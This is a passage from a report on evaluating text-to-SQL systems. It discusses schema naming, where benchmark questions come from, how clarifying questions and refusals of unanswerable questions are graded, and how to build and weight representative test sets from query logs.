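With the lookup, meaningless names lowered Gemini's score by one point, well within the variation between runs. The score of Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, fell from 64.2 to 60.7 percent. Without the lookup, Gemini had done well only because the original names were easy to guess from the business terms. The agent couldn't see the schema in that condition, so the fall to 22.2 percent doesn't measure how cryptic names affect a model that can see it.

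Outdated documentation lowered scores more than the codes themselves did. In another version of the renamed databases, about 9 percent of the descriptions still contained the old names. Even with the lookup, Gemini's score fell to 84.4 percent and Qwen's to 37.5 percent. A firm with old databases may benefit more from keeping an accurate list of what each column means than from renaming the columns, and the list won't break programs that rely on the old names.

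Neither remedy necessarily makes clear what the codes stored in a column mean. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) describes a case where a better name did help. A model had to count carcinogenic compounds using a column called `label`, which contains plus and minus signs, and it wrongly chose the minus. When the column was renamed `carcinogenic_flag`, the model chose the plus. The meaning of a plus sign is clear under that name, but a model still could not work out what R means if the wholesaler's column were called `customer_status_code`.

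### Causes without a clean experiment

The evidence that size alone makes models fail is weak, although size is the most obvious difference between business databases and benchmarks. The 2024 edition of BEAVER merged the databases of Spider and BIRD into collections of 81 and 75 tables, close to BEAVER's own average of 77.5. The search program still found every table it needed for at least 95 percent of the questions on these collections, compared with 15 percent on BEAVER. Tables from unrelated databases are easy to tell apart, and each BEAVER question also needs more tables. The results on EntSQL are also evidence against size as the sole cause, because models do very badly on it even though it has only 35 tables, divided among 15 groups of databases.

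Missing foreign keys are another plausible cause. BEAVER lacks them and models do badly on its joins, but nobody seems to have added them to BEAVER and run the models again. In the closest experiment, Ranaldi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 but removed sample rows along with the foreign keys, so the missing keys may explain only part of the drop in scores.

Models also fail more often on questions with longer gold queries. On EntSQL, with the short extract, Claude Code solved 33.8 percent of the questions with gold queries under 200 tokens and 10.4 percent of those with gold queries over 400. Length only partly explains the differences between departments. Nearly nine in ten human resources questions have short gold queries, but average accuracy there was only 30.4 percent, compared with 20.2 percent in Union and Party affairs, which has no short ones. Long queries also tend to involve more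 tables, rules and calculations, any of which could be the cause. Some of the failures on long queries may also be due to errors in the answer key.

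## Do business users ask the kind of questions that benchmarks contain?

A benchmark can copy a company's schema exactly and still give misleading scores if nobody at the company would ask its questions. The questions may be more or less natural depending partly on whether the benchmark's makers wrote them before or after the database queries.

### Question first or query first

For BIRD and KaggleDBQA, people first wrote down what they wanted to know, and annotators then wrote the SQL. For WikiSQL, Spider 2.0 and BEAVER, the makers took existing queries and described them in words. The students who built Spider wrote the questions and SQL together, so they already had the SQL in mind when they phrased the questions.

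Someone describing the wholesaler's query would have its conditions in view and might write, "What is the total amount of orders placed from 1 July to 30 September 2026 by customers with status A or R?" Each condition in the query has a matching phrase in that question, so a model could answer it without knowing anything about the firm. The manager's own question, "What did active customers spend last quarter?", leaves the model to work out which status codes count as active and which dates the quarter covers.

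Starting from the query guarantees that every question has an answer in SQL, and the queries can come from real work, as some of BEAVER's do. But the questions can still be ambiguous, because a writer who knows what the query does may not notice that the words allow another reading. Jin and colleagues found ambiguous questions in about 15 percent of the Spider 2.0-Snow items they audited, nearly the same share as in BIRD.

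### What 80 students asked

Dörschner, Jäkel and Binnig (2026), in *Towards More Realistic Natural Language Queries in Text-to-SQL Benchmarks*, studied what people ask when they have a problem to solve and are not shown any SQL. They recruited 80 students from a university course on information management. Each student read a rough description of a database of either a company's employees or scientific publications, but did not see its schema. The student then read three problems, such as choosing researchers to collaborate with, and wrote up to ten questions to help solve each one.

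The students wrote 887 questions, in German. The questions averaged 9.7 words, and 17.5 percent were ungrammatical, mostly because of spelling or grammar slips. The researchers sorted them by whether a single SQL query could answer them:

| | Questions | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear enough to translate directly | 321 | 36 |
| Ambiguous, with several possible queries | 434 | 49 |
| Unanswerable in SQL from that database | 132 | 15 |

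They then listed the difficulties behind the last two groups. One question can have several.

| Difficulty | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous** | | |
| Relies on information that the question leaves out | "Which journal has publications that match my keywords?" | 166 |
| Leaves open which columns to return | "Which publications were released in 2025?" | 139 |
| Has a vague or incomplete filter | "How many old and new employees are there (date of hire)?" | 137 |
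| Uses a concept that the data may not capture | "Which journals are scientific?" | 45 |
| Leaves open how to combine values | "What are the five top paid departments?" | 32 |
| Has no recognisable meaning | "The number of which in publications cited publication is the highest?" | 30 |
| Uses a word that fits several parts of the schema | "Provide me with a list containing 10 frequently cited sources." | 3 |
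| **Unanswerable** | | |
| Asks about data that the database lacks | "Which author has the best average reader rating?" | 111 |
| Asks for something a query cannot produce | "What is my personal worth?" | 35 |
| Makes no sense for this kind of data | "Which publication has the highest number of publications?" | 4 |
| Needs more precise dates than the database stores | "Which publications have been released in the last 14 days?" | 3 |

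The 49 percent figure depends on a strict definition of ambiguity, under which a question can be ambiguous because it doesn't specify which columns to return. Most people asked which publications came out in 2025 would list the titles without finding the question unclear. Up to a third of the ambiguous questions may have had no problem except unspecified columns, and a grader that accepts several sets of columns could handle them. Dörschner and colleagues also attribute the questions with missing context to their own method. A student who wrote "my keywords" assumed that the system could identify the user, and a company's system often can do so from the login.

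The 111 questions about data the database didn't contain are harder to dismiss, because the students asked about reader reviews and word counts even though they had just read a list of what the database held.

Lessons in SQL did not make students' questions clearer. Before the course covered SQL, 36.5 percent of their questions were directly translatable, compared with 35.6 percent afterwards. However, about two thirds of the students who wrote questions before the lessons said they already knew something about databases, so this was not a comparison between beginners and trained users.

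The study also found that the description of a database shapes the wording of questions about it. The German description called a manager a "Führungskraft", and 85 percent of the students' references to managers used a form of that word, although "Manager" or "Abteilungsleiter" would be more usual. The same thing probably happened in KaggleDBQA, whose questions avoided the schema's wording but may have copied the wording of the column descriptions.

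The participants were students working on an imaginary problem, so the percentages may not apply to a company. An employee who works with the order data every day would probably ask less often for information it doesn't contain, but might use more unexplained shorthand, such as "active".

### Questions from people with a reason to ask

Hospital staff are closer to business users. For *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) polled 222 people at a Korean university hospital, including doctors, nurses and insurance reviewers, and collected 1,742 questions about patient records. The staff did not see a schema, but they saw examples of what to avoid, including ambiguous questions, so the poll can't show how often they would normally ask one. They still submitted some unanswerable questions, such as ones about a drug's effects or whether a patient had signed a consent form.

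Many of the staff's questions involved time, often in relative terms such as "yesterday" or "last month". A time column appears in 93 percent of the benchmark's queries, compared with 13 percent of Spider's, partly because the researchers systematically added time expressions to the questions. The right answer to a question about "last month" changes every month, so the researchers set the benchmark's clock permanently to one minute before midnight on 31 December 2105 and deleted all later records. The wholesaler would need a similar fix for any test question about "last quarter".

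The final benchmark keeps little of the staff's own wording. The researchers merged the questions into 230 templates, 174 of them answerable, and removed ambiguous phrasing. People and language models then paraphrased the templates, and a program filled in the details to produce about 24,000 questions. The benchmark is therefore good evidence of what hospital staff want to know, but poor evidence of how they would phrase their questions.

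A live service provides better evidence of how people word their questions. Fürst, Kosten and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Data Model Robustness of Text-to-SQL Systems*, ran a public question service, FootballDB, around the 2022 men's football World Cup and logged about 5,900 questions from several hundred people. These questions had the same kinds of problems as the students' questions. Some were ambiguous, unanswerable or unrelated to football. Many misspelt players' names, and some were not in English.

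People also rarely used the schema's terms. The database recorded a "home team" and an "away team" for each match, but users asked about Brazil against Germany. It stored "runner-up" as a prize, but they were about three times as likely to write something like "second place" or "lost in the final" as to write "runner-up". When users kept asking about clubs and coaches that the database did not cover, the researchers added the data. A firm can likewise learn what data people expect to find by looking at the questions its own database can't answer.

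Much of this variety is missing from the project's benchmark. Fürst and colleagues removed duplicates, unrelated questions and questions in other languages, chose a varied sample of the rest, and wrote SQL for it. Each version of the test has 100 questions. This is a sensible way to compare how well systems write SQL, but the score doesn't measure how a system handles the removed questions. Fürst and colleagues also published the raw log, so others can study those questions.

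Workplace logs suggest that many employees want help with something other than writing a new query. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn chatbot with more than 300 weekly users. Its most common uses are fixing queries, writing queries and finding the right data. A benchmark that contains only new questions tests only query writing. The right answer also depends on who is asking, because "click-through rate" means different things to the notifications and search teams.

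Experts in ten product areas wrote the 133 questions in LinkedIn's internal test, along with the gold queries. They accepted more than one answer for 60 percent of the questions, though these were not necessarily all ambiguous, since two tables can hold the same data. When experts reviewed answers from LinkedIn's chatbot, which was built on GPT-4o, they found a wrong filter in 24 percent and a wrong join in 4 percent. This pattern is closer to EntSQL's errors than to BEAVER's, and it is consistent with a workplace where the hard part is knowing what a colleague means by a word.

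None of these three studies reports what share of its users' questions were ambiguous, so the students' 49 percent cannot be compared with them. The closest workplace figure comes from a vendor. Singh (2026), in *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization*, reports that an inventory tool rejected 3.2 percent of 10,247 questions as off-topic and that about two thirds resembled earlier ones. Employees may well ask more routine questions than students with an open-ended problem. But the 3.2 percent includes only off-topic questions, not relevant ones that the data could not answer.

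### Grading a clarifying question

*Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025) argues that people leave details out because they expect the system to do part of the work, as they would with a colleague. Vague questions are therefore not necessarily the user's fault. A good analyst fills in the obvious details and asks about the rest. Execution accuracy can't measure this, because a system gets no credit for asking.

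*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tests systems with a simulated user, which is played by three language models and has access to the question's intended meaning. At each turn, the system can write a query, ask a clarifying question or explain why it can't answer. The simulated user explains the meaning if the system asks about the real ambiguity, and declines to help if it asks something irrelevant. After at most three clarifying questions, the system must commit to a query or a refusal.

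Each ambiguous question appears twice, with a different intended meaning each time. For example, one user who asks for "professors and students in engineering" wants all professors plus the engineering students, while another wants only the professors and students who are in engineering. A system that guesses will normally satisfy at most one of them, so guessing can't produce a high score.

The test used questions about BIRD and Spider databases, and ten models took it. They treated about half of the ambiguous questions as clear. The main experiment then told each model what kind of question it had, which removed that source of error. These are the average scores on ambiguous questions about the BIRD databases:

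| Condition | Correct queries (%) |
|---|---|
| The model must answer at once | 20.3 |
| The model may ask the simulated user | 64.6 |
| The model receives the intended meaning in advance | 72.4 |

Asking the user for clarification recovered most of the lost accuracy, and one relevant question was usually enough. Models scored 53.7 percent when they had to identify the question type themselves, mainly because they did not ask. When Claude Haiku 5.5, the only commercial model tested, mistook ambiguous questions for clear ones, it asked for clarification in 3 percent of conversations. When it was told that the same questions were ambiguous, it asked in 60 percent.

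Nine of the ten models were open, and none was among the strongest available, so the best current models may ask for clarification more often. Language models also wrote the questions. Two experts checked a sample of 130, judging 83 percent of the gold queries correct and both meanings natural in 84 percent of the ambiguous cases. The simulated user is also more helpful than a real one because it never gives a vague or mistaken reply. A busy manager asked which customers count as active might answer "the usual ones."

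A system could also do well by asking about everything, which real users would not tolerate. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore limit the number of questions in *BIRD-INTERACT*. They took clear tasks and made them ambiguous, for example by making the wording vague or deleting an entry from the supplied knowledge. Each task in the full set has about four such ambiguities, and the system may ask one question for each, plus a few extra depending on how patient the user is supposed to be. If it solves the first task, it gets a follow-up that depends on the result. In October 2025, GPT-5 completed 8.67 percent of the tasks in a guided conversation and 17 percent when it could choose whether to ask the user or explore the database. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times, so these scores show only that the test was hard at the time.

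### Grading a refusal

A system should decline an unanswerable question and, ideally, explain what is missing. *EHRSQL* grades this by precision, the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of answerable questions that it answers correctly. On one of the two hospital databases, a small older model that answered everything had a precision of 64 percent and a recall of 95 percent. When it declined the questions on which its confidence was lowest, precision rose to 89 percent and recall fell to 91 percent. The researchers set the cut-off knowing that a third of the questions were unanswerable, which a real hospital could not do.

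Two numbers don't settle which system is better, because that depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, put that harm into the score as a penalty, *c*:

| | The system writes a query | The system declines |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | +1 if correct, −*c* if wrong | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | −*c* | +1 |

The final score is the average over all questions, as a percentage. With a penalty of 10, one wrong answer cancels ten right ones.

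Two of the tested systems show the penalty's effect. Both used GPT-3.5 to write queries and GPT-4o to screen out unanswerable questions. One, the more cautious, also had GPT-4o check each finished query and withhold any that looked wrong. The test had 476 answerable and 476 unanswerable questions about flights. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Bold system | Cautious system | Declining everything |
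|---|---|---|---|
| Correct queries | 376 | 43 | 0 |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 470 | 476 | 476 |
| Answerable questions declined | 19 | 430 | 476 |
| Harmful answers | 87 | 3 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty (%) | 88.9 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| Score with a penalty of 10 (%) | −2.5 | 51.4 | 50.0 |

With no penalty, the bold system scores 376 + 470 = 846 points out of 952, or 88.9 percent. With a penalty of 10 points per harmful answer, it loses 870 points for its 87 harmful answers and ends at −24, or −2.5 percent. The cautious system earns 519 points and loses only 30, so it ends at 489, or 51.4 percent. It scores higher than the bold system once the penalty for a harmful answer is about four times the credit for a right one.

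But few firms would want the cautious system, which answered 43 of the 476 answerable questions and barely beat a program that declines everything. Its score comes almost entirely from the unanswerable questions, which make up half of the test. If they made up 15 percent, as in the students' questions, and each system behaved as before, the cautious system would score about 17 percent, declining everything would score 15 percent, and the bold system would fall to about −65 percent. A firm that uses this kind of scoring should also report how many useful answers a system gives. It should set the penalty to match its own risks, since a wrong total in an informal sales question may waste a few minutes, but a wrong dose in a hospital could kill a patient.

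The result also depends on which unanswerable questions a test includes. *SCARE* (2025), a later test on hospital records, includes small talk such as "Did you grab coffee before rounds today?" A system should easily recognise that the database can't answer this. It is much harder to recognise a question about a plausible column that doesn't exist. One question in *TrustSQL* asks for the average "attendance capacity" of shows, but the database records only attendance. Even the cautious type of system averaged the attendance column and returned 1326.4. Like the wholesaler's 550, this figure looks plausible unless the user checks the query.

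*TrustSQL* leaves out ambiguous questions because resolving them takes a conversation. *ABISS* includes both ambiguous and unanswerable questions, and the difference between them can be small. It classifies a question with a vague word like "recent" as ambiguous, because the user can say what they meant, but classifies a question that depends on an undocumented company rule as unanswerable. The manager's question about active customers would therefore be unanswerable, although the manager could probably clarify it in one sentence.

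### Questions with no single right query

Managers also ask why something happened and what to do about it. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Bain vs. Agent McKinsey*, introduced CORGI, a benchmark for such questions, with ten synthetic databases modelled on companies like Airbnb and DoorDash. It divides business questions into four types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | Total sales of a toy on a given day |
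| Explanation | Why revenue at a chain's New York stores fell over the last 90 days |
| Prediction | Expected online sales of the toy next month |
| Recommendation | How to expand the toy's market in Europe next year |

Only the first type has a gold query. Revenue might fall because of a stock shortage, which the database could show, or because a competitor opened a shop nearby, which it probably could not. The researchers counted about four questions of the other three types in BIRD's development set, or 0.26 percent of the total.

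CORGI uses a set of language models to grade these answers. One model selects the criteria that apply, and others score the answer from 0 to 5 on criteria such as its structure, its use of data and how practical its advice is. The final score is the average. Recommendations scored 3.76 for structure but only 2.23 for practicality.

The scores depend heavily on which model judges the answers. GPT-4o scored the same answers 0.56 points higher on average than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did. The two judges also disagreed about which model was best, so a firm using their scores to choose a system would have chosen differently depending on the judge. On questions that ask for an explanation, Gemini ranked GPT-4o's answers first of three, while GPT-4o ranked its own answers last.

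Li, Tao and colleagues also describe CORGI as about 21 percent harder than BIRD, but that figure is based only on how often queries ran without an error, and all the tested models are now out of date. A language model wrote CORGI's questions, so they can't show how often managers ask for explanations or advice.

A narrower approach grades only the query but allows for interpretation. For open-ended questions, Akgül and colleagues give a judge a ten-point scale: two points for a query that runs, two for relevant tables and joins, three for the right columns, two for a useful result, and one for a reasonable reading of ambiguous terms. This is fairer than requiring a match with one gold query, but it can score a plausible mistake too highly. A judge that hasn't been told about the wholesaler's status R could easily give full marks to the query that returned 550.

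Tests differ on whether a system should attempt such questions. *TrustSQL* includes the request "Identify the top three significant features that influence attendance" and gives a point for declining it, because SQL alone can't do that analysis. CORGI would treat a similar request as a normal business question and penalize a refusal. Each rule makes sense for the systems its test was designed for. An agent that can run statistical analyses as well as queries should probably attempt the request, and a firm testing such an agent on *TrustSQL* would need to change the answer key.

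## What makes a small test set representative?

A test set can only represent a particular use, and a firm has to choose that use before it writes the questions. The wholesaler might want to know how often the tool will correctly answer the questions its sales managers ask of the sales database in 2027. If the users, the database, the questions or the period change, the score may no longer be a good prediction. For example, if the firm later gives the tool to its accountants, the managers' score may be a poor guide to how well it works for them. The systems that Liao and colleagues tested did far better on one company's human resources questions than on its finance questions.

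### Schema, mix and difficulty

A test can be realistic in one respect and unrealistic in another. The insurance test by Sequeda and colleagues used an industry-standard schema, but its mix of questions may not have been realistic. About half of its 43 questions needed more than four tables, and there is no evidence that an insurer's staff ask such questions half the time.

FootballDB, the World Cup question service, has nearly the opposite problem. After cleaning its log, Fürst and colleagues grouped the remaining questions by subject and dropped those that closely resembled the most typical question in each group. "Who won the world cup in 2014?" and the same question about 2018 would count as one. From the roughly 1,000 questions left, they drew 400 to cover different levels of SQL difficulty and used 100 of those as the test set.

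The test uses real questions but doesn't reflect how often fans asked them, because a question that hundreds of fans asked counts the same as one that a single fan asked. The test is probably also harder than normal use. Its queries average about 3 on Spider's difficulty scale, which runs from 1 (easy) to 4 (extra hard), and dropping near-identical questions probably removed many easy ones.

Difficulty can also rise because developers add questions that their system fails. *A Demonstration of SQLyzr* (Abedini, 2026) describes a platform that does this automatically. It finds the kinds of query on which a model scores below a chosen threshold and generates more questions of those kinds. This helps developers find weaknesses, but the score will tend to fall with each round even if users notice no change. A firm should keep such questions out of the set used to predict accuracy.

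### Where the questions come from

A firm that doesn't yet have a text-to-SQL tool has no record of what people would ask one, so it has to use substitutes, and each substitute leaves out some of those people.

| Source | Whose questions it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Query logs | People who can write SQL, and programs | Staff who can't write SQL, and questions that nobody turned into a query |
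| Existing reports | People with enough influence to get a report built | One-off questions and new concerns |
| Support requests to the data team | People who got stuck and asked for help | Easy questions, and people who gave up or asked a colleague |
| Questions written by analysts | People who know the data well | Vague wording, beginners' misunderstandings and questions the data can't answer |

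Database logs are plentiful, but many of the statements in them don't answer questions. van Renen, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Why TPC Is Not Enough*, analyzed a month of activity on Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse service. Only 48.9 percent of the statements were SELECT queries, which read data and could answer a question. Most of the rest loaded, changed or deleted data.

Limiting the log to reporting software does not solve the problem. Szlang, Bress and colleagues (2025), in *Workload Insights From The Snowflake Data Cloud*, studied 667 million statements that dashboard and reporting tools sent to Snowflake's service. Only 47 percent were SELECT queries, and another 31 percent only looked up details such as which tables exist. The tools also write SQL that few analysts would, so a gold query taken from such a log may be correct but strange. For example, the tools' most common aggregate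 function, which accounts for 58 percent of their aggregate function use, returns an arbitrary value from a group of rows. The tools use it to add descriptive columns.

Repetition makes it hard to tell how common a question is. In half of the Redshift databases, 80 percent of queries exactly repeated earlier ones. A dashboard that refreshes every five minutes sends 8,640 queries in a 30-day month, while a manager preparing for a monthly meeting may send one. Counting every run would fill the wholesaler's test with dashboard queries. If each distinct query counted once, a question that thirty managers ask would count no more than one that a single analyst asks. Counting the people who ask each question is probably better than either method. Repetition doesn't distort every statistic, since Szlang and colleagues found that removing duplicates hardly changed their results on how queries are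 built.

Logged queries also vary widely in size. Half of the SELECT queries on Redshift were no longer than about 260 characters, which is slightly longer than the analyst's query about active customers. The longest 1 percent had more than 16,000 characters. Among the Snowflake queries with joins, about a third had one or two joins and a fifth had more than ten. A small test set therefore needs typical queries to reflect everyday work, along with some of the long, complex ones that a purely typical selection would miss.

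Analysts can write test questions that don't appear in any log, but they often aren't the people who will use the tool. Chen and colleagues at LinkedIn built their chatbot mainly for employees who are used to reading charts but hardly know the underlying data. The experts who wrote its test questions would have known which data existed and what it was called, so their questions were probably easier to interpret than a beginner's.

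Once a tool is running, the best source is the record of questions users have asked it, but this leaves out people who tried the tool and left. Only about 20 percent of the LinkedIn chatbot's weekly users return the following week, while its heaviest users have more than 100 sessions a month. A random sample of sessions would mostly reflect the heavy users. To represent the typical employee, the firm should sample people first and then pick questions from each.

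### From 100,000 logged queries to 5,176

*Beyond the Harness*, an August 2026 study by two Amazon researchers, describes in unusual detail how they selected a test set from logs. They started with about 100,000 query profiles from a major online retailer. Each profile contains the SQL of a recurring job and data on its use, as recorded by the software that runs such jobs, so one-off questions were missing from the start. The researchers then applied three filters.

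| Filter | What it kept | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Queries that use at least one table from the business area under study | Drops questions that staff in that area answer from other tables, and keeps other departments' queries that happen to use one of its tables |
| Version | The latest version of each profile | Favors current practice, but drops earlier versions that may have answered a different question |
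| Execution | Queries that had run successfully in the past three years | Drops queries that people never got to work, and may keep some that rely on outdated rules |

These are sensible choices. The domain filter matches the test to its target. The version filter limits near-copies in the test and lowers the risk that a model is tested on one version of a query when another is among its examples. But the execution filter can't remove wrong queries that run without an error, such as the wholesaler's A-only query. The paper doesn't report how many queries each filter removed, so readers can't tell which of the three biases matters most.

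The remaining 5,176 queries had no usable questions. Analysts' old descriptions might have been out of date, so the researchers had a language model, Qwen Coder 3-30B, write a question for each query. The real SQL is therefore paired with machine-written questions. Qwen was also one of the two models tested, which could have given it a small advantage, but it still scored below the other model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

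Most of the remaining queries could not be run because they read tables that the test environment had no permission to use, or depended on earlier steps that the researchers could not recreate. For their main results, the researchers measured how closely the model's SQL resembled the original for a sample of 517 queries. They measured execution accuracy on another group of 102 queries that they could run, only 11 of which were also in the sample.

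On those 102 queries, Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.5 percent with ordinary documentation and 33.3 percent with reference cards that summarized past queries. The sample probably contains too many queries with few dependencies and unrestricted tables, so accuracy on the 5,176 may be lower. This matters less for the study's main purpose, comparing ways of giving a model information, but a firm that wants to predict how accurate a model will be for its users would need a different sample.

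### BenchPress

A firm that builds a test set from query logs needs a question for each query, and the people who can write them are usually busy database administrators. *BenchPress*, a 2025 tool from a team that includes makers of BEAVER, uses a language model to draft the questions. The user uploads a query log and a schema, and the tool retrieves the relevant tables for each query, along with similar queries that already have descriptions. If a query contains other queries, the tool splits it and describes each part separately. The model drafts four descriptions, and an expert ranks, edits or rejects them and can add facts that the model lacked. The tool uses these corrections in later drafts.

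To evaluate the tool, the team randomly assigned 18 people to three groups, balancing experienced and less experienced SQL users. Everyone described the same 30 queries from BEAVER and BIRD.

| Group | Accuracy on BEAVER (%) | Accuracy on BIRD (%) | Average time for all queries (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress | 86.1 | 100.0 | 28.1 |
| An ordinary chatbot, such as ChatGPT | 66.2 | 100.0 | 32.0 |
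| By hand, with the schema and logs | 60.1 | 87.8 | 183.9 |

Most of the time saving comes from using a language model at all. On the BEAVER queries, users took about 16 minutes with either BenchPress or the ordinary chatbot, but those using BenchPress were 20 points more accurate. The exact size of that accuracy difference is uncertain because each group had only about six people. Even with BenchPress, about one BEAVER description in seven was inaccurate, so the descriptions need another check before they become test questions.

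The study also measured accuracy in a way that doesn't reward natural questions. The researchers checked whether each description clearly stated the query's columns, calculations, grouping and sorting. They also asked a language model to rebuild the SQL from the description alone, and BenchPress produced the largest share of perfect reconstructions. A question that spells out the wholesaler's dates and status codes would score very well on both measures, while the manager's question about active customers, which is the one the wholesaler needs to test, would score badly. An expert could use BenchPress to work out what a query does and then ask a manager how they would ask the question.

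*BenchPress* also compares the queries and data of the university warehouse in an earlier edition of BEAVER with those of three public benchmarks, including FIBEN, which covers finance. The paper gives the benchmarks' figures as percentage differences from the warehouse's, which this report converts to approximate values.

| Average | Warehouse | Spider | BIRD | FIBEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per query | 99.8 | 18 | 31 | 162 |
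| Tables per query | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Columns per query | 11.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 9.7 |
| Aggregations per query | 5.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Columns per table | 15.6 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Uniqueness of column names (%) | 46 | 73 | 79 | 59 |

The warehouse's queries use more than twice as many tables as those in Spider or BIRD and at least six times as many aggregations, such as sums and counts. Its column names are also more repetitive, which makes it easier to pick the wrong one. FIBEN is closer to the warehouse in tables per query, and its queries are longer, but it has far fewer aggregations and its tables have far fewer columns. A benchmark can therefore resemble a warehouse on one measure and differ widely on another.

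Some of the paper's other figures look like mistakes. It gives BIRD about 45 tables per database, when the usual figure is about 7, and it seems to compare BIRD's rows per database with the warehouse's rows per table. It also reports that 15 percent of values are missing in the warehouse and none in the public benchmarks, but zero is hard to believe for BIRD, which uses real-world data.

A firm can make the same comparison between its own log and its draft test. If logged queries use two tables on average and test queries use five, the test is probably too hard. But a close match is only weak evidence that the test is representative. Averages don't show the very long and very short queries, or whether a question depends on an undocumented code. The log also contains only queries from people who can write SQL.

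### Weighting by use

A test doesn't need the same mix of questions as daily use, as long as the firm knows what the mix is. It can test each kind of question separately and then weight the results:

$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

Here *w*ₖ is the share of real questions that are of kind *k*, *a*ₖ is the system's accuracy on that kind, and *A* is its expected accuracy in use. Suppose the wholesaler's managers ask for simple lookups, reports that combine several tables, and performance metrics such as customer retention. For 1,000 questions, the calculation might look like this:

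| Kind of question | Share of use (%) | Accuracy (%) | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 60 | 95 | 570 | 30 |
| Multi-table reports | 30 | 70 | 210 | 90 |
| Performance metrics | 10 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| All | 100 | 81 | 810 | 190 |

The expected score is 81 percent. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, the firm would get 65 percent, the plain average of the three accuracies. The weights also need to be accurate. If metrics actually make up 20 percent of use and lookups 50 percent, the same system's expected score falls to 74.5 percent.

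The mix of simple and complex queries can greatly affect a model's score. In *Beyond the Harness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 48 percent of the simplest BEAVER queries right but only about 1.5 percent of the deeply nested ones. At those rates, a firm with nine simple queries for every deeply nested one could expect about 43 percent accuracy, while a firm with the reverse mix could expect about 6 percent.

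Abedini's platform automates part of this work. It sorts queries by structure into six categories and 36 subcategories, and can select test questions so that each category is as common as it is in a real workload. The ready-made version copies the mix in SQLShare, an online service where people ran their own SQL, but a firm can substitute its own mix. The test questions still come from Spider, BIRD and BEAVER, so they don't cover the firm's own schema and domain knowledge, even if the mix is realistic. Structural categories also don't capture what a query means. The wholesaler's right and wrong queries about active customers would fall into the same category because they have the same structure.

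Separate scores for each category are useful even without weights. In Abedini's thesis, *SQLyzr*, two systems had similar overall accuracy but different strengths and weaknesses by category. With scores like these, the wholesaler could choose the system that does better on the questions its managers ask most.

A weighted score treats all errors as equally bad. In the example, raising accuracy on lookups from 95 to 100 percent would add three points to the overall score, and so would raising accuracy on metrics from 30 to 60 percent. But a wrong phone number is a nuisance, while a wrong retention figure might lead the firm to cancel a successful product. The firm should count serious errors separately and decide in advance how many it will accept. It also needs enough questions that could produce such errors to measure how often they occur, even if managers rarely ask those questions.

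### Review, tuning and renewal

Experts should check the questions as well as the gold queries. Someone who works with the managers can say whether anyone would ask a question and what they would mean by it, and someone who knows the database, who may be a different person, can say whether the query answers it. Automated graders can reduce the work, but they don't replace this check. Akgül and colleagues found that automated grading matched the judgments of two senior data engineers at Amazon only 83 percent of the time, even when the engineers had a clear preference.

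A test stops predicting accuracy if developers tune the system until it passes. The usual remedy is to use one set of questions to find and fix problems and keep another that developers don't see. For its BEAVER experiment, *Beyond the Harness* chose its settings on development questions and then ran the chosen systems once on 300 held-out questions. The researchers also removed the held-out questions' gold queries from the examples that the systems could look up. Scores were higher on the development questions than on the held-out ones, as expected, because the settings were chosen for doing best on the development questions.

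Related questions complicate the split. Suppose the wholesaler puts "What did active customers spend last quarter?" in the development set and "How many active customers ordered in August?" in the held-out set. A developer who sees the first question fail will add the definition of "active", and the system will then get both right. Managers will benefit from this improvement, but the held-out question will no longer measure how the system handles a term that nobody has defined for it. Putting all questions about one business term in the same set avoids this problem.

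Schemas change too. LinkedIn regularly retires tables, and Chen and colleagues refresh most of their chatbot's information about tables every week. A test needs regular updates as well, because a gold query that relies on a retired table may fail or return old data. A system that correctly uses the replacement table would then be marked wrong.

Fürst and colleagues redesigned the FootballDB database twice, and the same 400 questions needed separate gold queries for each of the three designs, 1,200 in all. One system, ValueNet, scored 20 percent on the first two designs and 25 percent on the third. A firm that saw such a rise after a redesign might wrongly attribute it to a better model. To avoid this, it can run the same system on the old and new versions of the test before changing anything else.

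Questions and definitions also go out of date. If the wholesaler decides that returning customers no longer count as active, the gold query changes even though the schema does not. New products bring new questions, and managers may start asking harder ones once they trust the tool. A firm could replace part of its test with recent questions every few months and keep the rest unchanged so it can still compare scores over time.

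### Do small tests predict accuracy in use?

There is little direct evidence that results on small test sets reflect users' experience. The LinkedIn study comes closest, because it reports both a test result and a user survey. Experts rated answers to 124 of the 133 test questions from 1 to 5.

| Standard | Test answers that met it, according to experts (%) | Users who said the chatbot's queries met it (%) |
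|---|---|---|
| Correct or needing only minor changes | 53 | 39 |
| At least usable as a starting point | 77 | 95 |

The test looks too optimistic by the stricter standard and too pessimistic by the looser one, and the two scales differ too much to determine which is right. The experts judged individual answers with reference queries available, while users gave an overall impression and might not have noticed a wrong filter. Users pasted code from the chatbot into their SQL editor in a third of sessions, which suggests that the chatbot was useful but doesn't show that its code was correct.

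FootballDB allows a rougher comparison. During and shortly after the World Cup, users gave the live system, ValueNet, 174 positive and 949 negative votes, so about 15 percent were positive. The same system later scored between 20 and 25 percent on the 100-question test, after training on 300 examples. The figures are fairly close, but this may be luck. Users voted on only about a fifth of the generated queries, and people are probably more likely to vote when an answer annoys them. The test questions also came from the live log, so the score was not a prediction of live performance.

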